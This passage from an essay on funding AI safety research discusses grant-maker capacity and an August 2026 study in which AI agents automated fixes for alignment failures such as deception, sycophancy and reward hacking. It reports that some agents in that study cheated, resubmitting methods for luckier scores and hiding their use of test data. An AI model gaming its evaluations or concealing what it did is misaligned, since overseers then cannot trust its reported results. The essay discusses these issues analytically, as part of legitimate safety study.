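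One reader doubted this. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10M, and pointed out that another funder, SFF, hires temporary grant-makers who investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. The grant-maker replied that a good organisation may want a wider mix of funders, may not have a good enough use for the extra money, or may still be waiting in the queue. He added that the new staff would spend most of their time working out what the field lacks and finding founders to supply it.

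Creating organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient Giving closed an open call to make room for it. So the shortage of grant-makers doesn't fully explain its current approach. It uses its scarce staff time this way because it thinks the missing organisations matter more than the proposals it receives.

Small funders have the same shortage. FAR.AI, a research non-profit with $12M from Open Philanthropy to give away, says in *Grantmaking* that it can consider only researchers whom trusted experts have nominated. This keeps the number of applications manageable, but it excludes people the experts don't know, and a broad portfolio is supposed to reach such people too. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for regranting, but the recipients are still chosen by people Coefficient Giving already trusts.

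### When attempts become cheap

Researchers' time has always been a large part of the cost of attempting a research problem. AI systems can now do some of the work, and an Anthropic study from August 2026 suggests how cheap attempts could become. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to fix, including deception, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

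Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, try it on a small model for about half an hour and see the scores on three to five tests. The agents shared their code and results. The study ruled out any method that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

The best method closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. The other eight failures fell in between. For all ten, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

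The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the computers that trained the models, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

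Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea once and never saw its score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and could learn from each result. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good that method is. If every method were equally good and random error typically moved a score by 5 points, the best of 150 would still score about 13 points above average. The unseen test helps check for this, since luck on one set of tests shouldn't carry over to another.

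It is less clear that agents would do as well on problems without a score. The researchers chose failures that public tests already measure and left out problems such as ELK, where nobody can reliably mark the answers. Even with automatic scoring and software that inspected their code, some agents cheated. The researchers caught and excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs, but nobody knows how many other cases went undetected. Some agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and others hid their use of test data.

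Cheap AI agents strengthen the case for funding many attempts at problems where progress can be measured. The Alignment Project's smallest typical grant, £50,000, would pay for nearly 17,000 agent-hours at $4 each. A small university group could use them to search through hundreds of methods, which used to take a large staff. Companies have also started to subsidise such groups. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download.

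One organisation can also run thousands of attempts itself, and Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research on a large scale. It would have better access to models than small groups, and more engineers to build the software. Automation will favour a few secure organisations if frontier models are much better researchers than public ones and companies share them only with those organisations, but small groups will gain more if public models are nearly as good.

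Copies of one model may also share its blind spots. In the August study, the variety of the agents' methods stayed flat or fell slightly as their scores rose. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking became more novel than the human ideas, and sometimes worked better. So a funder can get more variety by asking for it, at least as measured by another AI.

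### Whether checking becomes the scarce resource

Suppose a funder has $20M, each attempt costs $10,000, and checking each result takes $40,000 of an expert's time. The funder can pay for 400 checked attempts. If AI made attempts free, the funder could pay for 500. If attempts still cost $10,000 but the cost of a check fell to $10,000, the funder could pay for 1,000. Once attempts are cheap, most of the remaining gain has to come from cheaper checking.

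In the August study, a computer could do nearly all of the checking because people had already built the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build or choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people then refine what the agents find. They also cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research can be dangerous where people have to judge the results, because they may miss an agent's mistakes.

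Resolution's researchers take this warning seriously. They plan to check theory and experiments against each other, so that a false result has to pass both. A computer can easily verify a formal proof, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem applies to a real AI system. Resolution expects its theories to simplify reality, and admits that mistakes in choosing what to prove or test can be very hard to catch. It doesn't claim that automation will work in time.

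Grant-makers may receive more applications than they can review, just as prize judges may with entries. If AI-written outlines bring UK AISI 8,000 applications instead of 800, the institute will need far more reviewers or have to rely on reputation and nominations, as Coefficient Giving and FAR.AI already do to some extent. More money would then go to people funders already know, even though cheap AI labour had made it easier for others to do the research.

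Funders could respond by paying for more checking, through grants to build tests, repeat experiments and look for errors in other people's proofs. Small grants suit much of this work. A test for deception doesn't need a $100M institute, and it is more convincing if its designers don't work for the team whose work it tests.
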